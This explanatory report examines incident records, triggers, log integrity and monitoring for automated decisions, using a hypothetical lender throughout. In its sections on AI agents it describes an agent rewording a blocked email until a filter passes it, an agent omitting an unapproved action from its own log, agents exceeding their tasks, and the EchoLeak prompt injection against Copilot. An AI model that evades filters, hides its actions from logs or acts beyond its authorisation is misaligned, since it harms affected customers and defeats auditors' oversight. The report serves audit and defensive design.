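Sources disagree about what the $1,000 threshold changed. FleetOwner calls it an added requirement to report crashes above that amount, while the Automotive Service Association's *Federal Government Announces Less Stringent Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes it as ending reporting for smaller crashes. The second description fits automated vehicles better, because FleetOwner itself says the original order covered any crash involving an automated driving system. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous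 Vehicles* also concludes that the amendment significantly eased some duties but left the basic structure unchanged.

Each change saves work, but some also remove information. A second report on the same crash is often redundant, though it may include something the first company left out. An empty monthly report lets a regulator distinguish a company with no crashes from one that forgot to report them. A five-day deadline should produce more complete reports, but it delays the warning.

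The damage threshold can hide a pattern of small faults, as can any rule based on the size of one event. If twenty cars with the same software each clip a bollard and need a $600 repair, none of the crashes has to be reported for property damage. Without those reports, the regulator can't detect the pattern, though a company still can if it logs the small crashes itself.

Property damage is one of several criteria for reporting a crash. According to NHTSA, a company must also report a crash if it killed someone, struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian, set off an airbag, required a tow truck or sent someone to hospital. The rule applies if the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. Without that window, a system could hand control back to the driver a second before impact, and the company could report that a human was driving.

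Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) supports keeping the order but criticizes the amendment for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that fail to report crashes. Such failures limit what any threshold can achieve, because lowering it from $1,000 to $500 would reveal nothing about a company that doesn't report its crashes.

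The change also complicates comparisons over time. If reports fall after June 2025, the cars may be safer, or companies may have stopped reporting small crashes. The lender would face the same problem if it raised its own threshold. It should then keep logging the events that no longer create records, so that it can work out how many records the old rule would have created.

### Too many alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as their number grows, especially if most are false. Hospital staff who override most drug warnings may have alert fatigue, although many of those overrides are justified.

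A more sensitive trigger can therefore lead an organisation to find fewer faults. Suppose the lender hires enough reviewers to read all 2,440 files, and they notice 90% of the faults, or 333 of 370. The lender then adds a trigger that creates 5,000 more records containing 100 more faults, and hires more staff to read those as well. If the reviewers become bored and notice only 70% of all the faults, they find 329 of 470, four fewer than before, despite reading about three times as many files.

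Those percentages are invented, and the real effect could be larger or smaller. Sidhu and colleagues describe checking large numbers of alerts as a growing burden on AI operators. They list the balance between sensitivity and alert fatigue as an open problem, so the lender has no established figure to copy.

It can measure the effect on its own staff by testing the reviewers with fictional files, as it would test loan officers. It should also mix the random sample into their monthly work without labelling it, because reviewers who know a file came from the sample may expect to find nothing and read it less carefully.

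Alert fatigue is a reason to limit alerts but a weak reason to limit records, because software can save the evidence on a decision without notifying anybody. An alert should go out only when a person needs to act soon, such as to stop a letter or switch off a faulty program. Grouping related alerts also helps. If an update to the statement reader produces 80 strange incomes in a morning, one alert about the update will get more attention than 80 about individual applicants.

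### When people know the threshold

People change their behaviour once they know what creates a record, and timed reviews are only one example. If a refusal without a supporting document needs a full record, an officer can avoid creating one by attaching a document that doesn't support the refusal. A branch manager whose bonus depends on having few complaints may persuade applicants to settle informally so that nobody opens a file.

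Money thresholds encourage the same behaviour. A company that must report crashes above $1,000 has a reason to choose the lower of two repair estimates. Cases can go unreported even without that motive, because an honest employee who is unsure whether a case qualifies may prefer the answer that involves less paperwork.

If the lender publishes a five-second cut-off and the number of six-second reviews in its data then triples, officers are probably timing their reviews to pass it. The threshold has then stopped measuring careless reviews, and the lender should look for something harder to fake, such as whether the officer opened the bank statement.

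Secret thresholds would be harder to game, but staff tend to work them out from which cases come back to them. They are also difficult for outsiders to criticise, and employees may reasonably feel it's unfair to be judged by a secret rule. It is better to tell staff which kinds of conduct create a record and to add an unpredictable random sample of cases. An officer can avoid one trigger by waiting six seconds, but random checks give them a reason to review every case properly.

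### Reviewing the triggers

AESIA recommends repeating the whole assessment at intervals that depend on how often the system and its circumstances change. CEN's draft requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log. The lender could review its triggers every quarter and whenever it changes the model, the statement reader or its lending policy.

The most useful figure for each trigger is the number of faults that no other trigger caught. In the example, complaints catch only 10% of faults, or 100 a month, and 30 of those also had an override. Without the complaint trigger, the lender would miss the other 70. If nearly all 100 had also had an override, the lender could save some effort by dropping the complaint trigger, although it would still have to answer the applicants.

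This test doesn't work for rare disasters. A trigger for unauthorised changes to customers' incomes may find nothing for three years and still be worth keeping, because one undetected case could affect every customer. The lender should test such a trigger by staging a harmless breach and checking that a record appears. If none does, three years without findings are only weak evidence that no unauthorised changes occurred.

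When a random check, a journalist or a court uncovers a mistake that created no record, the reviewer should work out which trigger could have caught it and how many other records that trigger would have created. Sometimes a suitable trigger would create too many records to justify using it. After the decorator's call, the lender could open a record for every self-employed applicant, but opening one for every statement that covers less than a year would catch the same fault with far fewer records.

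When the lender changes a threshold, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a month. It should also record the date of the change, the reason for it and who approved it. A manager under pressure to reduce the backlog can do so overnight by raising a threshold, and the monthly figures will look like an improvement unless someone can see that the rule has changed.

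## What must a record contain, and how far can it be trusted?

A trigger creates a record before anyone knows whether something went wrong, so the lender has to decide in advance what its records will contain. For example, the loan officer who approved the applicant with the one-off bonus had misread his income, and without a good record nobody else could have found that out.

### A record of one overridden refusal

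The officer reported the case as a model error, so it gets a full record, which might look like this:

| Item | Entry | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The officer reported a wrong income figure | The reason this case has a file |
| Times | 3 March: score at 9:12, officer opened the case at 11:40, decision and reason at 11:46. 4 March: letter sent | The order of events, and evidence that the officer gave her reason at the time |
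| Inputs | Bank statement and payslip; income of €2,400 a month, as the model received it; repayments of €780 a month on all debts, including the new loan | Any way to tell whether the software or the officer was wrong |
| Output | Score of 561; recommendation to refuse | Proof that the officer overrode the model |
| Versions and settings | Credit model 4.2; statement reader 2.7; cut-off score of 580 | The means to repeat the score and to find other cases that the same software handled |
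| Rule applied | Repayments may take up to 30% of regular income; policy of 1 February | A standard for judging the decision |
| People | The officer who decided; the compliance officer who holds the file | Someone to question, and someone responsible for the evidence |
| Reason | "Income averages €2,900 a month, not €2,400" | The officer's mistake |
| Outcome | Loan of €12,000 over four years | What the decision did, and any way to compare it with his repayments |
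| Linked records | Joint file on the statement reader | Signs that other applicants had the same problem |
| Route of challenge | Review by an officer who took no part in the decision; contact details | A way for the applicant to correct the record |

A reviewer could find the mistake in this file a year later. The payslip shows a salary of €2,400 a month and a single bonus of €6,000. The officer spread the bonus over the year, which gives (12 × 2,400 + 6,000) / 12 = €2,900 a month. The repayments take about 27% of that amount but 32.5% of his regular salary, which is above the limit.

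The reviewer needs the payslip to tell whether the officer's €2,900 or the model's €2,400 is correct, and the rule to tell whether the officer's miscount mattered.

It matters when a reason was recorded, because people explain decisions differently once they know the outcome. *Record Sufficiency* notes that US courts judge a public agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and treat later reasons with suspicion. If the officer wrote down her reason only after the applicant had defaulted, she might sincerely remember a better reason than the one she actually had.

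The software can fill in nearly all of this itself. The officer only has to type one sentence.

### Four uses and ten questions

The work on reviewability by Cobbe and colleagues left the format of individual records open. *Record Sufficiency*, by the independent researcher Amadeus Brandes, proposes a way to judge whether a format is complete. To count as sufficient, a record must be true. It must also let someone with nothing else to go on, apart from the documents it refers to, do four things:

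- explain why the decision came out as it did
- bound it, which means knowing what people may and may not rely on it for
- re-derive it, or see exactly why that is impossible
- challenge it.

Brandes derives ten questions from these uses. He justifies each one by imagining a record that answers the other nine and asking which use would then fail. He also applies the questions to the DSA's public database of content moderation decisions, first to the database's format and then to 25 real statements from 25 platforms.

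| Question | Needed to | Does the DSA format have a place for the answer? | Statements with a full answer, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who claimed it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the claim not already settled? | Explain, bound | No | 0 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Yes | 25 |
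| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Yes | 7 |
| What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four | Yes | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | Bound | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | Bound, challenge | No | 1 |
| Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Re-derive | No | 0 |
| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge | No | 0 |

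The lender's sample record answers most of these questions but lacks three entries. It should state that the approval doesn't show the applicant could afford a larger loan, in case a colleague later assumes it does. It should state that the approval depends on the applicant still having his job when the lender pays out the loan. It should also explain that anyone can rerun the score and the income calculation, but not the officer's judgement.

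The DSA database doesn't show how to challenge a decision because it has no field for that information, which platforms must give the affected user directly. The weak answers about material and rules matter more, because the format has fields for both. One statement had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In another, the platform explained that it had copied the decision date into the field for the content's date so that it could upload the statement.

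The counts of seven are uncertain. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no one else repeated the work independently. The standard for what counted as a specific reason also became stricter partway through, and under the stricter standard each count of seven falls to one. The one statement that still qualifies explains that a browser extension was removed for requesting two named permissions it did not use. The sample is also small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. It is safer to conclude that a mandatory field often contains something useless than to rely on any particular percentage.

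### What software can check

Software can check a record far faster than a person can, but it detects only some kinds of defect. Brandes wrote three synthetic records, one about a disputed dataset label, one about permission to publish an image, and one about a change to a clinical trial's registration. He then made 164 altered copies, each with one defect, and ran four automatic checks on them. The simplest compares a record with a template that lists the required sections.

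| Defect | Copies | Caught by the template | Caught by at least one of the four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is blank | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field that this type of decision needs is missing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Two parts contradict each other, for example because evidence is dated after the decision | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The template even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should answer the ten questions were empty.

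These numbers can't predict how many defects the checks would catch in practice. Brandes designed the template, the records, the defects and the checks, so the perfect score in the last column shows only that the checks work as intended. The empty record is stronger evidence, because one example is enough to prove that a valid record can be useless.

Two further records show problems that none of the four checks can catch. In the first, Brandes rewrote the label decision so that a split vote appeared unanimous. The false record passed every check and read well. Only a comparison with the voting system's log would have exposed it.

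The other record was truthful, but the decision was wrong. A rule covered only changes made after a trial had started, and the system applied it to an earlier change. This record also passed every check, but a careful reader could find the error by comparing the two dates. The record of the misread bonus is of this kind, since every entry accurately describes what the officer saw, did and thought.

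The lender should therefore have its software reject records with blank answers or impossible dates, and have a person check a sample of the rest, looking out for stock phrases. The example records that came with Brandes's format used identical text on how to challenge a decision for five unrelated types of decision. Nobody has yet tested whether people find more mistakes with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one.

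### What records of AI agents need

An AI agent's mistake may lie in any of the many steps it works through, whereas a loan decision takes one set of inputs and produces one output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sorts the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, interpret, decide or act correctly, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

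When the lender's data-correction agent changed twelve addresses instead of one, the cause could have been any of these:

| Possible cause | Group | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An update made the agent search by building instead of by customer | System | The change log and the developer's standing instructions to the agent |
| The officer's request was ambiguous | Contextual | The request exactly as she typed it |
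| The customer database returned twelve people for one name | Contextual | The database's reply, its version and any error messages |
| The agent had the right customer but decided to "correct" her neighbours too | Cognitive error | The agent's written reasoning and its actions |

If the lender kept only the list of changed addresses, it couldn't tell these causes apart, and each needs a different repair. The written reasoning is often the most revealing evidence, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, so an investigator should compare it with what the agent did.

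EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little an outsider can learn without such evidence. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant disclose private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Public notices described what could happen, but not whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Without knowing that, an outsider can't judge whether the fix addressed the cause.

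An investigator may also need to reproduce the incident, which requires the same model version and settings, and sometimes access to the code that connects the model to its tools. The lender would depend on its supplier for much of this, so it should settle access in the contract. By the time someone investigates, the supplier may have retired the version involved.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to extend this kind of list to attacks on agents. They add three things that matter for the lender:

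- What the agent read from and wrote to its memory. Suppose a fraudster plants a false note in the agent's memory in March and the agent acts on it in October. If the lender deletes its logs after six months, the legal minimum, the planting will have disappeared.
- How much freedom the agent had, both by design and in practice. An officer may have had to approve every change on paper but have clicked "approve all" that morning.
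- Whose identity the agent used for each action. If it used the officer's account, the database will show her name beside twelve changes she never requested.

These recommendations come from expert judgement, and nobody has tested which entries investigators would use. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which entries should be mandatory.

### Five conditions for auditing an agent

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what must be true before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. They identify five conditions:

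- Action recoverability. The auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. A log showing that the agent searched a database, but not what it searched for, fails this condition.
- Lifecycle coverage. The auditor can see the surrounding steps. If a filter blocked an email and the agent reworded it until it got through, a log of the final email alone makes it look routine.
- Policy checkability. The record contains what the auditor needs to decide whether the agent followed a particular rule.
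- Responsibility attribution. The auditor can follow the chain from the person who asked for the task, through any other agents and tools, to the action.
- Evidence integrity. The auditor can detect later changes to the record.

Nian and colleagues prove a consequence of the third condition: if a rule depends on a fact the record never includes, the record can't show whether anyone followed the rule, however many other events it contains. If the lender's log has no field for officers' approvals of income changes, even a million entries can't show whether the agent obeyed the approval rule. The auditor has to report the question as undecidable, and the lender has to add the field.

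Nian and colleagues argue that an audit needs all five of these conditions and no others. Their conclusion depends partly on how they define a verdict, so a different definition could produce a different list. For example, they treat privacy as a limit on how to collect evidence rather than as a condition. The list is still useful as a check, because a system can meet any four of the conditions and fail the fifth.

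Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it happened and writing a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a convincing reason to skip these steps.

### Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Logs differ in how well they protect evidence from tampering. People can edit the weakest logs without leaving a trace. In an append-only log, they can add entries but not delete or reorder old ones. A hash-chained log goes further by making changes to old entries detectable, and a signed log also lets an outsider verify who supplied the entries.

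A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from some data. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the previous fingerprint:

h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(e₂, h₁)
h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the log entries and H is the hash function that calculates their fingerprints. Real hash functions are complicated so that nobody can work out a different entry with the same fingerprint. A toy version that shows how the chain works adds the amount in the entry to three times the previous fingerprint, divides the sum by 97 and keeps the remainder.

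Suppose the agent sets three customers' incomes to €2,400, €1,900 and €3,100. The first fingerprint is 72, the remainder when 2,400 is divided by 97. The second comes from 1,900 + 3 × 72 = 2,116, which leaves a remainder of 79 when divided by 97. The third comes from 3,100 + 3 × 79 = 3,337, which leaves 39.

| What happened to the log | Amounts in the log | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| The agent logged all three changes | 2,400; 1,900; 3,100 | 72, 79, 39 |
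| Someone later altered the first amount and recalculated the chain | 2,900; 1,900; 3,100 | 87, 27, 77 |
| The agent never logged the second change | 2,400; 3,100 | 72, 18 |

If someone alters the first amount without recalculating the fingerprints, the fingerprints no longer match the entries. If they recalculate the whole chain, it looks consistent again, but the last fingerprint changes from 39 to 77. An auditor who received 39 at the time will notice the change. The lender should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint, for example every evening, to someone outside the team that runs the agent.

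None of this helps if the agent never logged the second change. The auditor receives 18 that evening, and years later the log will still produce 18, because every entry is genuine and unaltered.

Zhao et al. prove this point in general. Suppose that in one version of a month, an agent takes only approved actions, and in another it also takes an unapproved action and leaves it out of its log. The two logs are identical, including their signatures and fingerprints, so an auditor who sees only the log can't tell which version happened.

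Zhao et al. give a worked example of an agent that emails documents for a firm. Its signed log passes every test and lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. The auditor can't tell from the gateway who sent the fourth, since a person could have used the same account, but does know that there is a discrepancy to explain. Zhao et al. also cite a recent preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

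Proving that something went wrong is easier than proving that nothing did. One email with no recorded approval disproves the claim that a person approves every email, if the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs an independent record that would include any unapproved email, and must match every email in it to an approval.

The lender can get such a record from its customer database if the agent can't edit the database's own log. Each night, software should compare that log with the agent's log and flag any change that appears in only one. If the change is only in the database's log, the agent may have failed to log it; if it is only in the agent's log, it may have failed or may never have happened. The comparison will miss anything that bypasses the database. It will also miss customer data that the agent copied without changing, unless the database logs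 what the agent reads.

The same method works for people. If an officer notes in a file that she phoned an applicant to check his income, the lender's phone system can show whether there was a call, but not what they said.

### When staff work around the record

The people who write records can also make them unreliable. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners, 87 of whom reported automatic recording. Asked whether record-keeping had changed their organisation, 58 said it had, and 50 of those called the change positive. Some described colleagues who had become more careful about customers' details. But 23 reported resistance or evasion. One described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit.

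A hash-chained log would expose that trick because both sets of changes would appear in it. But it would not reveal that an officer had delayed an entry, chosen the most flattering code for an event, or settled something in conversation so that it never entered the system.

The survey doesn't show how common any of this is. Chappidi and colleagues recruited people with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and selected those who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Most had five years' experience or less. People who build and manage such systems may think better of record-keeping than the staff who have to fill in the forms. Respondents also can't report evasion they never noticed, so 23 could be too low. But the figure combines secret evasion with open objections, and arguing against a pointless form doesn't falsify a record.

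The survey does suggest one reason for evasion. It found that 47% of respondents said their organisation used its records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". The officer who misread the bonus would have little reason to admit it if her manager counted such admissions in her annual review.

Non-punitive reporting is one possible response to evasion. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", meaning broadly that people aren't punished for honest mistakes. The rules also require identifying details to be removed. A duty to report can therefore coexist with fair treatment of the reporter, but the same approach may not reduce evasion at a lender, where officers' mistakes are less likely to kill them and they may feel less need to report.

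The lender could promise not to discipline officers for honest errors they report, and keep the records out of performance reviews. The promise can't cover officers who falsify records, because protecting them would make the records even less trustworthy. The lender also has to keep its promise when an officer first reports an expensive mistake, because staff will judge the promise by what happens to her.

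### Privacy, retention and access

A bank statement is sensitive no matter how much else the record contains. Chappidi and colleagues describe three data protection principles that limit what the lender can keep: it should collect only the data it needs, use that data only for the intended purpose, and delete it when that purpose ends. For example, the lender shouldn't use a file meant for investigating errors for marketing.

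Deleting data to protect people can also hide harm to them. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of a British police force that used face recognition and deleted the images of people the system didn't recognise. This protected passers-by but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. If the lender deleted the data of everyone it refused, it likewise couldn't check whether it had refused women unfairly.

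Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a fixed initial period, and longer if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest longer periods for risky uses, such as financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for the provider to store nothing. If the lender did this for its agent, it would have to keep its own logs or accept that some incidents would stay unexplained.

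Extending the retention period only helps if someone asks before it ends. The misread bonus may not cause trouble until the borrower falls behind two years later, long after a 30-day or six-month period has ended. The lender should set the period according to how long a mistake can stay hidden, as the draft European logging standard does for irreversible harm. For this loan, that means at least the four years of repayments, plus whatever time the law gives the borrower to bring a claim.

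Some people who have a reason to see the record need only part of it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports contain redacted logs and that the developer keep the complete ones for investigators. Another reason to separate the two, from Pustozerova and colleagues, is that an attacker could cause an incident at a company that must report it, hoping the report will reveal the company's secrets.

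For standardised reports, they recommend broad categories instead of free text, and warn that a rare combination of categories can still identify someone. This seems to conflict with *Record Sufficiency*, which shows how little a reader learns from a stock category. The lender can follow both by writing two documents. Its internal file needs the payslip, the €2,900 and the officer's own words. A report to an industry database could include only the fact that an officer miscalculated an income after overriding a model.

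The lender should also log every time someone opens a record. An employee who looks up his neighbour's bank statement leaves no other trace, and the neighbour wouldn't know to complain.

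## What do separate records show that continuous monitoring does not, and the reverse?

A good record explains one decision. It can't show that the hypothetical lender is refusing more people than it did last month, because that is a fact about thousands of decisions. To notice the increase, the lender needs continuous monitoring, which tracks a system's behaviour all the time through rates, averages and alerts.

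| | Investigable record | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One decision or event, or a group with a shared cause | All decisions in a period, or all those in a subgroup |
| Timing | Starts when a trigger applies, sometimes months after the decision | Runs all the time, but needs many decisions to separate a change from chance |
| Audience | The person affected, an investigator, a court | The team that runs the system, its managers, sometimes a regulator |
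| Evidence kept | Documents, inputs, versions, reasons | Counts and averages, often without names |
| Question answered | What happened in this case, and why? | Has the system's behaviour changed, and for which groups? |

### The approval rate at the lender

Suppose the lender makes 100,000 decisions a month and normally approves 60% of applicants. The rate will vary slightly even if nothing changes at the lender, because different people apply each month. The standard deviation, a common measure of such variation, is

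√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0015

or about 0.15 percentage points. Chance alone moves the rate by more than two standard deviations in only about one month in twenty, so the lender might set an alert at 0.3 points, which is about 300 decisions.

Suppose the statement reader misreads forty incomes in a month, and the model refuses forty people it would otherwise have approved. The approval rate falls by 0.04 points, to 59.96%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. But the decorator's file was enough to expose the fault, because it contained both her bank statement and the wrong income.

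A different fault could show up clearly in the approval rate even though no single file reveals it. Imagine that a new version of the credit model gives many applicants slightly lower scores, and the approval rate falls to 59%. The drop is more than six standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But a reviewer who opens one of the refusals will find a correct income, a score just below the cut-off and a decision that follows the lender's policy. Nothing in the file shows whether the refusal is one of the 1,000 extra ones or one of the 40,000 that would have happened anyway.

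Even a fall of this size takes time to show up in monitoring. The lender makes about 3,300 decisions a day, and the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so the first day would look fairly normal. Over a week, or about 23,000 decisions, the standard deviation is 0.32 points and the fall stands out. By then the lender has refused about 230 extra people. A lender with 1,000 applicants a month would need almost two years to make as many decisions. The parole board, with forty cases a month, can learn very little from its monthly rate and has to rely much more on its files.

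These figures assume that the mix of applicants stays the same and that one person's result doesn't affect another's. Real rates vary more, for instance when a large employer closes and many people apply at once, so the lender should check the formula against the variation in its past rates before it sets an alert. Mistakes can also cancel out. If an update wrongly refuses 500 people and wrongly approves 500 others, the approval rate stays at 60%.

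The lender could find the forty refusals by monitoring if it knew which applicants to check. Suppose 400 of the month's applicants sent a statement covering less than a year, and the lender usually approves 60% of such people too. Forty wrongful refusals would cut their approval rate to 50%, a fall of about four standard deviations for a group of that size. But nobody had a reason to count these applicants separately before the decorator called.

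Monitoring every subgroup anyone can think of is a poor substitute for that call. With 200 subgroups, about nine would fall beyond two standard deviations every month by chance alone, and somebody would have to look into all nine.

### Three ways to find harm in hospitals

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared three methods of detecting adverse events, using the same 795 patient records from three large US hospitals. They defined adverse events as unintended physical injuries from medical care that needed extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that caused death.

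The first method was each hospital's own system for voluntary incident reports. The second used automated indicators that search the codes hospitals assign when a patient leaves. In the third, trained reviewers searched each chart for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether care had injured the patient, and a physician checked the result.

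At one of the hospitals, a separate physician-led team also reviewed all the available information on the sampled patients. The researchers used this review as a benchmark to estimate each method's recall, the share of injured patients it identified.

| Method | Adverse events found at the three hospitals | Recall at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review guided by triggers | 354 | 94.9% |
| Automated indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
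| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

The counts add up to 393, the total that Classen and colleagues give for all three methods combined. Either no two methods found the same event, which would be surprising, or the total counts some events more than once. The gap between the counts is so wide that double counting would hardly affect the comparison. A better reason for caution is that five of the ten researchers worked for the institute that developed the chart-review tool.

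The automated indicators did badly partly because they had little data to search. A discharge code may record that a patient had a bleed but not that the bleed followed a wrong dose, which the chart would show. A broader automated classification that used many more codes had a recall of 46.6% at the same hospital, and it wrongly flagged about 10% of the patients who had no adverse event. An organisation can therefore improve its monitoring a great deal without matching a careful reading of the evidence.

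The chart review took place after the patients had left, so it couldn't prevent any of the injuries it found. Both the reviewers and the benchmark team would have missed an injury that nobody wrote down.

Hospital care is only an analogy for AI decisions. Nurses and physicians keep observing a patient after a mistake, so a reviewer may find evidence of it in their notes. A lender usually stops adding to an applicant's file after a refusal. The voluntary reports also came through the hospitals' internal systems, so their poor result is weak evidence about customer complaints. In Microsoft's generative AI services, people reported 38.3% of the incidents.

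Faults are also much rarer at the lender. About a third of the hospital admissions involved an adverse event, so roughly 70% of the patients flagged by the broader classification would have had one. In the lender's example month, 1,000 of 100,000 decisions were seriously wrong. A check with the same accuracy would flag 466 of them, along with about 9,800 sound decisions. Fewer than 5% of the flagged decisions would be seriously wrong, which is below the 6% at which an investigation pays for itself.

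### What a crash recorder saves

The hospital reviewers could return to a full chart for every patient. Many systems produce too much data to keep it all, so engineers hold detailed evidence briefly and save it only if a triggering event occurs.

Cars do this with an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed, throttle and braking. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the recorder captures data in a temporary memory buffer that it updates at regular intervals. When a crash exceeds a set threshold or an air bag deploys, the recorder writes the data to permanent memory. It needs a small reserve of power to finish writing, because the crash may cut off the battery.

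The rule that FindLaw reproduces requires a vehicle's recorder to lock the data after an air bag deployment so that nothing can overwrite it. The recorder stores up to two less severe events, subject to further conditions.

The length of the buffer limits what an investigator can learn. US rules originally required five seconds of pre-crash data, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) describes a Virginia Tech study of whether that was long enough. Five seconds of data missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road.

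The researchers then used recordings of everyday driving to measure how long drivers' pre-crash actions last. Twenty seconds covered 90% of the cases they analysed. Without the intersection cases, 12.3 seconds would have been enough. Intersection cases take longer because a driver may approach, misjudge a light and cross several lanes.

NHTSA therefore chose twenty seconds of recording at ten readings a second, which gives about 200 readings of each measurement instead of ten. Manufacturers objected that the extra memory and backup power would force them to redesign cars in the middle of a model's life. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gives them more time. A quarter of a manufacturer's new cars with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers.

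A buffer of this kind doesn't go back far enough to capture a mechanic's mistake last month. It also saves nothing unless a trigger occurs. Suppose a car's automatic braking fails and the driver swerves just in time to miss a child. Because the car doesn't crash and no air bag deploys, the recorder overwrites the evidence within seconds, even though another car with the same fault may hit someone.

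### Deciding what to keep after a request ends

Software engineers use a similar method called tail sampling. As a request passes through several programs, each one adds log entries to a shared record called a trace. The system holds the trace until the request ends, then keeps or discards it. It might keep every trace with an error or a long delay, plus a random 1% of the rest. This works better than choosing at the start, when nobody knows which requests will fail.

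Tail sampling would still have lost the decorator's evidence, because her request ended a week before she called, with no error or delay. Tail sampling is useful for faults that show up before the request ends, but a wrong decision often doesn't show up by then.

The lender needs a buffer that keeps data long enough for its slower triggers to occur. It could choose the length the way the crash researchers did, by measuring how long the relevant events take. If 90% of complaints arrive within five months of the decision, a six-month buffer would keep the evidence for at least that share, but not for mistakes that surface years later, as the misread bonus might.

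Other triggers can be slow too. OpenAI took about two months to learn that one of its agents had opened non-public files in an Australian Medicare portal. By then, a 30-day buffer would no longer have held the records of that event.

Some causes predate everything that a buffer of any sensible length would hold. If the lender trained its model two years ago on loans that a clerk had wrongly marked as defaults, the logs from the day of a refusal would not show the clerk's mistake. The lender should permanently store background material such as training data, test results and each program's version history.

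### Three layers of oversight

Oversight requires both monitoring rates and reading individual records, and different people often do these jobs. Gaube and colleagues, who divide human oversight into three layers, give the example of an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language isn't English and can lower their scores.

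| Layer | Task | In the hiring example | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Check individual outputs and correct or stop them | A hiring manager gets warnings about poor audio and can ignore the score | A loan officer reviews a borderline application |
| Systemic | Watch many cases and retrain or redesign the system | A technician compares scores across groups and can stop the system | The model team watches the approval rate |
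| Compliance | Enforce laws and contracts | Compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair, and can also stop the system | The compliance officer investigates files and can order changes |

The layers depend on people passing cases between them. An applicant with a strong accent and a cheap microphone might get a score of 35%. The hiring manager sees the warning, watches the video herself and invites him to an interview. That solves his problem, but unless she also reports the case, the technician may later notice that non-native speakers get lower scores without knowing that the transcripts are to blame. With her report, the technician knows to compare transcription errors as well.

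The technician can also tell the hiring manager when scores for one group have dropped, so that the manager can take extra care with those applicants while someone looks for the cause.

Another of their examples, air traffic control, shows what people in the systemic layer need from individual cases. Controllers in different sectors report similar problems, and their supervisors look for a common theme. The system also logs intermediate steps, such as the wind estimate it used to predict an aircraft's path, so that an expert can trace why a prediction was wrong. A monthly accuracy figure for all predictions would not reveal that the wind estimate was the problem.

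The hiring example should require an investigable record but doesn't. It says only that overseers should report to the other layers. They could do that with three short emails, and nobody would be responsible for keeping the video, the transcript and the score together. By working through this example, Gaube and colleagues also found that two designated overseers could each leave an issue to the other. A single file with a named holder would help with both problems.

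They applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This tested whether the template was practical, not whether it reduced harm.

### Could monitoring everything replace triggers?

If the lender permanently stored every input, document and action, it would never have to guess which decisions might matter later. This is a serious argument against relying on triggers. In the lender's example month, overrides and complaints together missed 630 of the 1,000 faults. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that organisations may not know in advance which measurements they will need to judge how severe an incident was.

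The argument is convincing about preserving evidence, and it supports keeping a short record of every high-risk decision. But both the stored evidence and the short records help only if someone looks at them.

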